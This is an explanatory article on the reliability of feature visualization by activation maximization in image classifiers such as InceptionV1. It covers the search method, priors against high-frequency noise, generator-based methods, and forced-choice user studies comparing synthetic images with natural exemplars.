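# The reliability of feature visualization by activation maximization

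## What is feature visualization, and what would make it reliable?

Feature visualization is a way to find out what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to. A researcher picks one part, starts from an image of random noise, and runs a program that changes the pixels step by step to increase that part's output. This process is called activation maximization. The resulting picture often contains something recognizable, such as fur, a wheel or a curved line, and researchers present it as an explanation of what the part detects. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count such studies among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. People disagree about how far to trust the pictures, partly because they mean different things by "reliable".

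### Networks, units and activations

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network turns that grid into a list of scores, one per category, by passing the numbers through a series of layers. A convolutional layer uses filters, which are small blocks of numbers, called weights, that slide across the grid. At every position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. It then replaces negative totals with zero, which gives a new grid, called a channel, with one number per position. A layer has many filters and so produces many channels, which form the input to the next layer.

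A program sets the weights during training. It compares the network's scores with the correct labels for a very large number of photographs and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The designers therefore know the arithmetic of every filter but not what any filter has come to detect.

A *unit* is one measurable part of the network, and its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given input. In most research on feature visualization, the unit is a whole channel. A channel outputs a grid of numbers, which researchers usually average over all positions to get a single activation, as in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). By this measure, a channel that detects wheels has a high activation for a photograph with several wheels, wherever they are in the picture. A unit can also be a single neuron,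 such as the output that gives the score for one category.

Much of this research concerns a single network, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions* and which later papers mostly call InceptionV1. It has 22 layers, and its characteristic component is the inception module, which applies filters of several sizes to the same input in parallel and merges the results into one layer (*A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, 2018). InceptionV1 set a new best result in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in recognizing objects in photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) recounts the contest's history.

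ImageNet is the collection of labelled photographs used in the contest. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) reports that it has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, including "sea snake", "sandwich" and "leopard", and that the labels came largely from crowdsourcing. Most of the networks that researchers have visualized were trained on ImageNet, and most of the photographs they use to check the results also come from it.

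### Two ways to find out what a unit responds to

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the question of what a neuron responds to back to the 1950s, when the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording cells in its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly at edges with a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call an image that makes a cell fire strongly the cell's preferred stimulus.

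The same experiment is quicker on an artificial network and needs no animal. A researcher runs every photograph in a dataset through the network, records the unit's activation for each, and keeps the photographs with the highest activations, commonly the top nine. These photographs are called *natural exemplars*.

Nguyen and colleagues list several weaknesses of the procedure. It takes a lot of computation, and the dataset may lack the images that would activate the unit most. A set of strongly activating photographs is also not a description of the unit. Finally, a photograph usually contains several things, so if a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a case of this last problem in early-layer features, which are often active in only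 a few small patches of a photograph, sometimes a single one, so the whole photograph reveals almost nothing about them.

The alternative is to make the image. If $f(x)$ stands for the unit's activation when the network receives image $x$, the goal is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

where "arg max" means the input at which $f$ is largest, as opposed to the largest value itself. Nobody can try every possible image, so the search climbs. The program computes the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the activation, and moves all the pixels a little in that direction:

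$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\epsilon$ is the step size. Training a network involves the same kind of calculation, but changes the weights instead of the image. The function $f$ generally has many peaks, and a climb from random noise ends on one that may not be the highest. A published feature visualization is therefore an approximation to $x^*$.

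### From 2009 to the present

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and named it activation maximization. They objected to dataset search, much as later writers did, because it is unclear how many samples to keep, how to combine them, and which part of each sample matters. Their formula also requires the image to have a fixed norm (an overall magnitude computed from all the pixel values). Without some such limit, the problem may have no solution. For example, a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, which larger pixel values can increase without end. With this limit, the best image for a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of its own filter, so in this one case the answer is exact and anyone can check it.

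Erhan and colleagues had to study deeper units by experiment, using two kinds of three-layer network on very small images (28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes). They started the search from nine random images per unit and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer units yielded shapes resembling digits. On 20-by-20-pixel patches, however, the search no longer led to a single pattern, and they doubted that one simple picture could represent a high-layer unit for larger images.

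*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, extended the idea from those early networks to convolutional image classifiers. A different problem then became prominent. Without constraints, the search tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything. Much of the work in the following years went into priors, which are constraints that push the image towards something recognizable. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several, on the grounds that earlier images had been hard to recognize.

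In November 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published an image for every channel of InceptionV1 in *Feature Visualization* (2017). Google Research's blog post announcing the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, patterns, parts of objects and whole objects. The main experiments on reliability have tested the article's method.

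Papers from 2025 and 2026 often apply activation maximization to learned combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activations into many features, few of them active at once. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) does the same inside an image generator and shows dataset examples alongside the results. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the 2017 method to check directions in a network's activations that are supposed to represent concepts such as "car" or "horse", and notes that the images can be hard to interpret. *DEXTER* (2025) and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) use synthetic images as an intermediate step in producing explanations in words.

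### What advocates claimed, and what they conceded

The main argument for synthetic images was about causation, not convenience. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimization separates what causes a unit's response from what merely tends to occur alongside the cause. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went further, arguing that a feature visualization establishes a causal link because "everything in the resulting image was added to cause the neuron to fire more."

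Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate the claim with dogs. Suppose one unit responds to a dog's eye and another to a dog's whole face. Photographs that show the eye nearly always show the face too, so the two units might have the same natural exemplars. Their synthetic images should differ, because adding a muzzle would not increase the eye unit's activation. The eye unit's image should show only eyes, while the face unit's should combine the eyes, muzzle and ears.

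This describes the search fairly, since apart from the influence of priors, each change to the image follows the gradient toward higher activation. The argument shows that the features in the image are together enough to activate the unit, but not that each feature is necessary or that the same features are at work when the unit responds to a photograph.

The 2017 article contains an example of the gap. For one unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1, the basic search produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which might suggest that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then searched for several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. They concluded that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur, which would make the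 eyes in the first image misleading, as details in a photograph can be. Photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

Olah and colleagues noted that an optimized image can be a genuine example of what activates a unit and still show only one facet of it. Dataset search has the advantage here, they wrote, because it finds varied examples, including ones that activate the unit only weakly or moderately. They also acknowledged that optimizing without a prior produces noise, while a strong prior learned from real photographs produces convincing images but makes it unclear which parts came from the network and which from the prior. Some units respond to unrelated things, such as one that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and they took this as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong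 thing to visualize. They concluded that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and that it needs to be used with other tools. For that reason, they paired it with dataset examples, which show how the unit behaves in practice and whether it responds to a second kind of thing.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) collect several doubts about feature visualization: researchers design the priors partly to make the images look good, published examples may be hand-picked, and an image that maximizes a unit's activation doesn't show what activates the unit to 70 per cent of its peak. These doubts concern more than one failing, and later experiments tested three separate properties.

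**Usefulness for prediction.** An image is reliable in this sense if a person who has seen it can predict how the unit will respond to something new. Borowski and colleagues tested this by showing participants a unit's synthetic images and asking which of two photographs activates the unit strongly. The experiment includes natural exemplars as a baseline because participants might do as well or better with a few photographs, even if synthetic images help them beat chance. Zimmermann and colleagues tested a prediction closer to the causal claim by asking which of two patches leaves the activation higher when it covers part of a photograph.

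**Agreement with ordinary processing.** This property concerns only the network, not a human viewer. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue that if an image explains how a network recognizes cats, the network should process it much as it processes photographs of cats. When fed back into the network, the image should activate many of the same units in the layers before the cat unit. An image that activates the cat unit just as strongly through different units shows one way to activate it, but perhaps one that no photograph of a cat uses.

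**Resistance to manipulation.** Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's image without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Their formal definition describes the reverse case, in which two units $u$ and $v$ behave differently but the method $m$ produces the same image for both, so $m(u) = m(v)$. Anyone who relies on the images has reason to worry about both cases, especially someone who did not train the network, such as a regulator examining a company's model.

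An image can have one of these properties and lack another. A natural exemplar is an ordinary photograph, so it agrees perfectly with ordinary processing, but if it shows a bird on a branch, a viewer may still be unable to tell which of the two mattered. Conversely, Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images helped people make predictions well above chance, yet Geirhos and colleagues found a mismatch with ordinary processing when they used the same 2017 method to make images for the output units of InceptionV1. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, those images had little more in common with photographs of the matching category than unrelated photographs did. Good results on both counts would still not protect against tampering. Geirhos and colleagues also altered networks so that visualizing their units produced entirely unrelated pictures, while accuracy on ImageNet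 photographs changed little or not at all.

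## How are the images made, and how much of them comes from the method?

The network's weights and the search procedure determine a feature visualization. The researcher leaves the weights unchanged and designs the search. The basic search is a few lines of arithmetic, but on image classifiers it rarely produces a picture anyone can interpret. Researchers have therefore kept adding to it, and each addition affects what the pictures show.

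### The search, step by step

The search starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixel values along the gradient of the unit's activation $f(x)$. To compute the gradient, the program runs the current image through the network and then works backwards from the unit to the pixels. At each layer, it uses the weights to calculate how much a small change in that layer's inputs would change the activation. The result is one number for each colour value of each pixel.

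The search stops after a set number of steps or when the activation reaches a chosen level. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*.

The researcher also has to decide what $f$ measures. For an output unit, it could be the raw score for a category or the probability that the network calculates from all the scores. *Feature Visualization* recommends the raw score, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of the other categories. But as Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey, an image that maximizes the raw score for "hartebeest" will probably also raise the score for "impala", since the two antelopes look alike, so it may not show what is distinctive about the hartebeest unit.

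Erhan and colleagues kept the norm fixed by rescaling the image after each step to the average norm of the images in their dataset. They also tried keeping the pixels of their digit images between 0 and 1, the range of the real digits, but this gave worse results.

### Why the plain search produces noise

Nguyen and colleagues ran the plain search, without any prior, on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. The network classified the resulting image as a bell pepper, but to a person it looked like coloured static. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) had already presented many such images, some of which networks classified with 99.99 per cent confidence.

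Most of this static is high-frequency, meaning it changes within a few pixels. Low-frequency patterns change gradually, like the shading of a sky. Researchers have found several reasons why the gradient favours high frequencies, but no researcher claims to explain it fully.

One reason is how networks shrink their grids. A filter with a stride of 2 moves two positions at a time instead of one. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a uniform image of 16 by 16 pixels and a two-by-two filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. At a stride of 2, the filter's positions don't overlap, so each pixel meets only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is therefore 1 for three pixels in every two-by-two block and −1 for the fourth. At a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would meet all four weights, so its gradient would be their sum, 2. The larger stride puts a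 repeating pattern into the gradient of a uniform image, and the search copies that pattern into the picture.

Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small block of a channel, has a similar effect. The gradient reaches only the positions that supplied those numbers. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found more high-frequency power in the gradients of networks that use max-pooling than in those of networks that average each block instead.

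*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* offers a third explanation as a tentative hypothesis. In photographs, coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones. Among the edge filters in the first layer, the five that detect the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, and the five that detect the finest had an average of 5.4. To use both kinds of information, a second-layer unit would have to learn larger weights for the fine patterns. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would favour changes to fine detail.

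The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. Both come from the same calculation. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on these methods, points out that the main difference is the starting image. The search for a high "ostrich" score ends in static when it starts from random noise. When it starts from a photograph of a school bus, it can end in an image that still looks like a school bus but that the network labels an ostrich.

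The noise is a valid result of the search, because the unit does respond strongly to it. It is less clear whether such patterns also matter when the network processes photographs. An essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems notes that nobody has conclusively shown that natural images lack them. If natural images do contain them, a method that removes them from the visualization may also remove something the network uses.

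Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, showed that the noise depends on how the network was trained. They trained one copy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, in the standard way. For the other they used adversarial training, which chooses the weights $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

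Here $L_\theta$ is the error on photograph $x$ with the correct label $y$, and $\delta$ is a change to the photograph no larger than $\varepsilon$. The network learns to classify each photograph correctly even after the worst such change. Engstrom and colleagues then searched, without penalties, for images that strongly activate units in the second-to-last layer. For the standard network, the results mostly looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. For the adversarially trained network, the search produced recognizable features, which stayed the same across different starting images and also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. This is good evidence that readable images don't always need a prior. But the two networks have learned different things, so clear images from the adversarially trained network don't show what units in the standard network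 respond to.

### Penalties on fine detail

For networks with standard training, the most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty $R(x)$ that is large when the image looks unnatural:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big( f(x) - R(x) \big)$$

A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalizes fine patterns. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports fairly good images with this penalty alone. Alternatively, the program can blur the image slightly every few steps. As *Feature Visualization* explains, blurring is equivalent to penalizing the square of each pattern's strength, more heavily at higher frequencies.

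A constructed example shows how much such a penalty can change. Suppose a unit responds to only two patterns, a coarse one with weight $w_1 = 1$ and a fine one with weight $w_2 = 3$. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of the two patterns in the image, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the penalties on them. The search maximizes

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(c_1 x_1^2 + c_2 x_2^2\right)$$

At the maximum, a small change in $x_i$ makes no difference, so $w_i - c_i x_i = 0$ and therefore $x_i = w_i / c_i$. The result depends on the penalties as follows:

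| Penalties $(c_1, c_2)$ | Coarse pattern $x_1$ | Fine pattern $x_2$ | What the picture mainly shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | the fine pattern |
| (1, 9) | 1 | 1/3 | the coarse pattern |

The unit is the same in both rows, but the relative strength of the two patterns in the picture is reversed. A penalty nine times as large is plausible, because a penalty that grows with the square of the frequency is nine times as large for a pattern three times as fine. In the second row, the two patterns contribute equally to the activation ($1 \times 1$ and $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$), although the coarse one is three times as strong in the picture. A unit with weights 1 and 1/3 and equal penalties would produce the same picture. In this example, anyone who knows the penalties can recover the weights, since $w_i = c_i x_i$. No such correction is available for a real unit, which depends on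 its input in a far more complicated way.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) contains a real case of the same effect. The paper combined four operations: shrinking all pixel values towards zero, blurring, and two kinds of clipping, which set a pixel to zero if its value or its contribution to the activation is small. From 300 random combinations of settings, it selected four that complemented each other and used each to visualize the "gorilla" output of one network. Some of the resulting images consist of fine detail and others of broad shapes. Some fill the whole frame, while others show only a sparse outline of the important regions. The paper recommends looking at the images from all four combinations together, though it used a single combination for most of its other images.

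Clipping also affects the background. According to the paper, without clipping every pixel shifts towards some pattern that slightly raises the activation. An empty background in a clipped image may therefore mean only that the background contributed less than the threshold.

Frequency penalties suppress genuine features along with noise, because edges are also fine detail. People who use these penalties acknowledge the problem, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the complaint. A bilateral filter reduces the problem by smoothing the image while preserving sharp boundaries. Smoothing the gradient instead of the image is another option, since a fine pattern can still build up if the gradient reinforces it at every step.

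### Shifting and rotating the image

The second family of remedies adds no explicit penalty. Before each step, the program shifts the image by a random number of pixels (called jitter), and often rotates and rescales it slightly. If $\tau$ stands for such a random change, the search now maximizes the average activation over all of them:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[ f(\tau(x)) \big]$$

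*Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019) applies the method to networks that outline tumours in brain scans. It describes jitter as adding a border to the image and then optimizing a different image-sized window at each step. Jitter and slight rotation together greatly reduced the high-frequency noise.

The two-by-two filter from earlier shows why random shifts help. If the image shifts at random by zero or one pixel in each direction, every pixel meets each of the four weights equally often. Its average gradient is $(1 + 1 + 1 - 1)/4 = 0.5$, the same everywhere, and the grid disappears. Averaging removes patterns that depend on the exact position of single pixels, but it largely preserves a broad curve, which hardly changes when it moves by a pixel. The method therefore favours features that tolerate small movements. The researcher has added this preference, though it is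 a reasonable one for explaining how a network handles photographs.

For InceptionV1, *Feature Visualization* applied the same sequence of transformations at every step: pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16, rescale it by up to 5 per cent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels, and crop the padding. The same approach worked less well on networks that control simulated robots. For these networks, *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) got its best results by combining blur, scaling and jitter, but some high-frequency patterns from the strided convolutions remained.

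### Searching in Fourier space

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from very coarse to very fine. The Fourier transform calculates the strength and position of each wave, and the inverse transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, turns these numbers back into pixels. In the 2017 method, the program adjusts the waves instead of the pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(s \odot z)$$

The search changes the numbers in $z$, and $s$ multiplies each by a fixed scale that is larger for coarse waves, so each step changes the image's coarse structure more than its fine detail. *Feature Visualization* set the scales to give all frequencies equal energy, and treated colours similarly, using correlations between colours measured in the training photographs. The search therefore uses some information about real photographs, even though it includes no photographs.

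Mathematicians call such a change of coordinates preconditioning. It doesn't move the peaks of $f$, but it changes the direction and speed of the climb, and so possibly which peak the search reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were unsure whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. Their searches were still improving slowly after many steps, which suggested that it only adds speed, but it also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when they turned off everything else.

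The constructed example shows how both can be true. Suppose the weights stay at 1 and 3 and the penalties stay equal, but the coarse pattern is scaled by 1 and the fine pattern by 1/3. The scale applies twice, once to the gradient and once when the program converts $z$ back into an image, so the fine pattern initially grows $3 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{1}{3}$ as fast as the coarse one. Early in the search, the ratio of coarse to fine in the picture is 1 : 1/3, as it was with the heavy penalty. If the search runs long enough, the ratio still reaches 1 : 3. The number of steps then affects the picture as much as a penalty would.

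Optimization in Fourier space remains in use. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) adopts it for the original purpose of suppressing high-frequency noise.

### Learned image generators

Penalties and random shifts improve an image's texture more than its overall composition. A visualization of the "bell pepper" output may contain several scattered pieces of pepper, and it is unclear whether the network never learned the shape of a whole pepper or pieces were just easier to add during the search. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, addressed this problem by using a second network that had learned to generate images.

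The second network, a generator $G$, takes a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, and outputs an image. Its training had three goals. Given CaffeNet's activations for a photograph, it had to reproduce the photograph, produce an image with similar activations, and make the result hard for another network to distinguish from a real photograph. To visualize a unit, the program leaves both networks unchanged and searches for the best code $y$:

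$$y^* = \arg\max_y \big( f(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\| \big)$$

The picture is $G(y^*)$. The small penalty ($\lambda = 0.005$) and a limit on each number keep the code within the range that real photographs produce. The search can reach only images that the generator can make, so the results have natural colours and coherent objects, and some look almost like photographs.

Because of that restriction, the pictures might show the generator rather than the unit. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three new networks on 2,000 categories each, half containing ordinary ImageNet photographs and half containing altered copies. They cut the copies into quarters and rearranged them for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. The same generator produced cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out detail for the units trained on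 altered photographs, and mostly normal images for the others.

They also investigated why some images don't show a whole object. Only 2 per cent of the training photographs in the "school bus" category showed the bus in a typical full view. When they moved these photographs into their own category and retrained the network, the new unit's image showed an entire bus with wheels and windows.

These are strong tests because they change what a unit learns and check whether its picture changes accordingly. They show that the generator doesn't impose its own colours and composition on everything, but not that it is accurate in detail, since cutting up or blurring an object changes it much more than, for example, altering the shape of an ear. All the networks in these tests also shared CaffeNet's architecture, and the generator had learned from CaffeNet's activations. Image quality was lower for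 InceptionV1 and lower still for a 50-layer ResNet. The generator also produced poor images of human and animal faces, so the picture of a face-detecting unit could look strange for reasons unrelated to the unit.

### Does a pattern come from the network or the prior?

Despite these tests, Nguyen and colleagues shared the 2017 article's concern about strong priors, and warned in their 2019 survey that a feature in the picture could come from the prior, the network or both. Fel, Boissin and colleagues go further in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), saying that the two contributions cannot be separated when the prior is a learned generator. They consider hand-designed penalties and random shifts more faithful because these depend only on the network under study. The constructed example suggests that this overrates penalties,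 which can reverse a picture even though they contain no learned images.

The usual reply is that images made without a prior can't be interpreted. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) found the plain method's results on brain-scan networks "not insightful" and so tried several priors. *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (2018) questions whether mixing the prior's contribution with the network's is a problem at all, since a prior may make the features more realistic and meaningful. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) accepts that a prior is needed but calls it a "pre-interpretation", a step that someone must take before anyone can interpret the image intuitively.

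The reply shows that people need some prior to read the images of standard networks, but not that they interpret the images correctly. The way researchers chose their priors gives reason for caution. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings for their generator method that produced the best-looking images, and they reported no correlation between how strongly an image activates a unit and how recognizable it is. So a clear image doesn't show that the search has come closer to the unit's maximum.

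Researchers kept the procedures that made the pictures understandable. The essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems compares this practice to adjusting an analysis until the result is significant. It argues that such work is legitimate as exploration but cannot confirm a hypothesis, so nobody can infer from understandable pictures that networks have understandable parts.

A partial check is to visualize the same unit with several priors, as in the gorilla example. A feature that appears under all of them is more likely to come from the network. But almost every prior suppresses fine detail, so the pictures can agree even if the unit also relies on fine detail that all of them leave out.

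The settings of the 2017 method, which the main experiments on reliability adopted, come from work on InceptionV1 and don't transfer well to all later networks. Fel and colleagues report that deeper networks need more and larger random transformations, and that for two newer classifiers, ResNet50V2 and the vision transformer ViT, the 2017 method fails however many transformations they apply. They averaged the frequencies in the method's images for all 1,000 outputs of ViT and found far more high-frequency energy than in ImageNet photographs, which they had not seen with older networks such as VGG. This failure led them to develop MACO, one of several newer methods. It also makes networks harder to compare, because if InceptionV1 yields clear pictures and ViT yields noise, the difference may come from what their units detect or from how well the settings suit each network.

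## Do the images help people predict which photographs activate a unit?

A viewer may find a picture easy to read and still learn little from it about the unit. Borowski and colleagues were the first to test whether people can use such pictures to predict how units in a network's middle layers respond. Earlier user studies of explanation methods had dealt only with a network's final decisions.

### The forced-choice task

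Each trial concerns one unit of InceptionV1. In the full version of the task, the participant sees nine reference images on one side of the screen that activate the unit strongly, and nine on the other that give it very low activations. (Borowski and colleagues recorded activations before the network replaces negative totals with zero, so the lowest ones are negative.) Two photographs, the query images, appear in the middle, one that activates the unit strongly and one that gives it a very low activation. The participant has no time limit to pick the one that seems to belong with the strongly activating references and rate their confidence from 1 to 3. The program then reveals the correct answer.

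The task is a two-alternative forced choice, so guessing is correct 50 per cent of the time. It requires no technical knowledge. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the reference images were a computer program's "favorite" and "non-favorite" images, and asked which query image would also be a favourite.

The query images are always photographs, but the references differ between conditions. In one condition, the references are synthetic images made with the 2017 method, including the term that rewards differences between images of the same unit. In another, they are natural exemplars. A third condition has no references, to measure how well people do from the query images alone.

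Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, to estimate the most that the images could help. For each unit, they ranked the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set by how strongly they activated it. The network had not seen these photographs in training. In the full version, the strongly activating query came from ranks 91 to 110 and the other query from the 20 lowest. Different participants saw different photographs for the same unit, so the results don't depend on a few pictures.

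### Photographs helped more than synthetic images

In Experiment I, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. Of these, 36 were sampled at random from all nine inception modules, and the other nine looked especially easy to interpret. Experiment II had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and 80 units, 20 of which had also appeared in Experiment I. Participants in Experiment II saw either one or nine references of each kind, with or without the weakly activating ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a margin of two standard errors.

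| Experiment and references shown | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| I: nine strong, nine weak | 82 ± 4 | 92 ± 2 |
| II: nine strong, nine weak | 72 ± 4 | 91 ± 3 |
| II: one strong only | 64 ± 5 | 73 ± 4 |

Participants in Experiment I were close to chance without reference images and did better with synthetic ones, so the synthetic images do carry information about the unit. But Borowski and colleagues had included photographs as a simple baseline, and were surprised to find them more helpful. In Experiment I, people made more than twice as many errors with synthetic images as with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds slower and less confident with synthetic images. Photographs were also more helpful in all four displays of Experiment II, and in most layers of the network.

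The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. With the same display, accuracy with synthetic images was ten points lower in Experiment II than in Experiment I, while accuracy with photographs hardly changed. Experiment II had different participants, and most of its units were new, so either change could explain the drop.

Participants also did better with nine references than with one. Adding weakly activating references helped too, especially with photographs. Published work often shows a single synthetic image per unit, which puts readers in a position similar to that of the participants in the last row of the table, who were right about 64 per cent of the time.

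Experts and lay people performed about equally well in Experiment II ($p = 0.44$ for the difference), which gives little evidence that reading feature visualizations takes training. Both groups did better with photographs than with feature visualizations. Experiment I gave little support to the suspicion that published images come from unusually clear units. Participants were only slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones, and the difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone, though it was when Borowski and colleagues combined the two ($p = 0.035$). Hand-picking therefore probably has a small effect, but the experiment had only ten participants and could not measure it precisely.

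Results for single units varied much more. For one unit in a late middle layer, four of the ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images and nine did with photographs. For a unit in the last inception module, the numbers were reversed, so photographs are not better for every unit. But with only ten answers per unit, some such cases would occur by chance.

When Borowski and colleagues looked through the images, the easy units seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes, while the reference images for the hard units had no obvious common theme. One early unit appeared to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. The stripes were clear in its photographs, but their orientation looked random in its synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues suspected that the term that rewards differences between images caused this, along with settings that nobody had tuned for that layer.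 If so, part of the synthetic images' disadvantage comes from the search procedure rather than from the idea of maximizing an activation.

Participants also rated how well a unit's synthetic images explained its natural exemplars, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings ranged widely and averaged close to zero. Some participants described the synthetic images as exhausting to understand. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the correct answer.

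### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison may unfairly favor photographs as references because the queries are photographs too. Participants who see natural exemplars can compare photographs with photographs, while those who see synthetic images have to work out what a strange, often unrealistic texture would look like in an ordinary scene.

Borowski and colleagues defended their use of natural queries with two arguments. First, people want explanations mainly to understand what a network does with natural images. Second, advocates had claimed that synthetic images show more precisely what a unit responds to. If that precision helped people predict responses to photographs, it should have improved their answers.

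The reply makes a convincing practical case for looking at photographs first to predict which photographs will activate a unit. It is less convincing about understanding, because a person can match photographs without knowing which feature matters. If a unit responds to feathers, for example, nearly all its natural exemplars will show birds, and so will the strongly activating query. A participant who thinks the unit detects beaks, or branches and sky, will still choose the correct photograph. Only a photograph of something like a feather pillow, or of a bird whose plumage is out of view, would reveal the error, and such photographs are seldom among those that activate the unit most or least. The occlusion experiment, in which participants predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, comes closer to testing whether they know which feature matters.

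In nearly every case, the synthetic images also activated their unit about ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the search as soon as the activation matched that of the photographs. The resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so using them would not have made the comparison fairer. The recognizable content of a feature visualization therefore appears only at activations far above those that photographs produce.

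The experiments compared synthetic images with photographs, whereas the 2017 article had recommended using both. Borowski and colleagues noted that the combination might help people more than either kind alone, but left that question to later studies. Their results are therefore evidence against replacing photographs with synthetic images, but not against using both.

### Nine networks instead of one

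Later networks were larger and more accurate than InceptionV1, and were trained on far more images. Their units might also have been easier to understand, because when a network has more units, fewer of them need to respond to several unrelated things. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the same forced-choice task on nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two were first trained on 400 million images with captions.

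The main comparison used 84 random units from each network, with 30 answers per unit from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Including additional tests, the study covered 767 units and more than 1,900 people. The workers gave 133,310 answers, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. The checks removed people who failed obvious control trials, finished implausibly fast, or nearly always chose the same position on the screen. They also removed 10,570 otherwise acceptable answers that came from repeat participants.

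Because the 2017 settings suit InceptionV1 and might have disadvantaged other networks, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the search for each unit. It ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped once progress levelled off. They also weighted differences between the images as heavily as they could while keeping every image at least as activating as the best photograph. They found no acceptable procedure for the two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches instead of sliding filters across it. An existing method produced intelligible pictures only by adding large amounts of noise, which they considered little better than a random search. The comparison between synthetic and natural references therefore covers seven of the nine networks.

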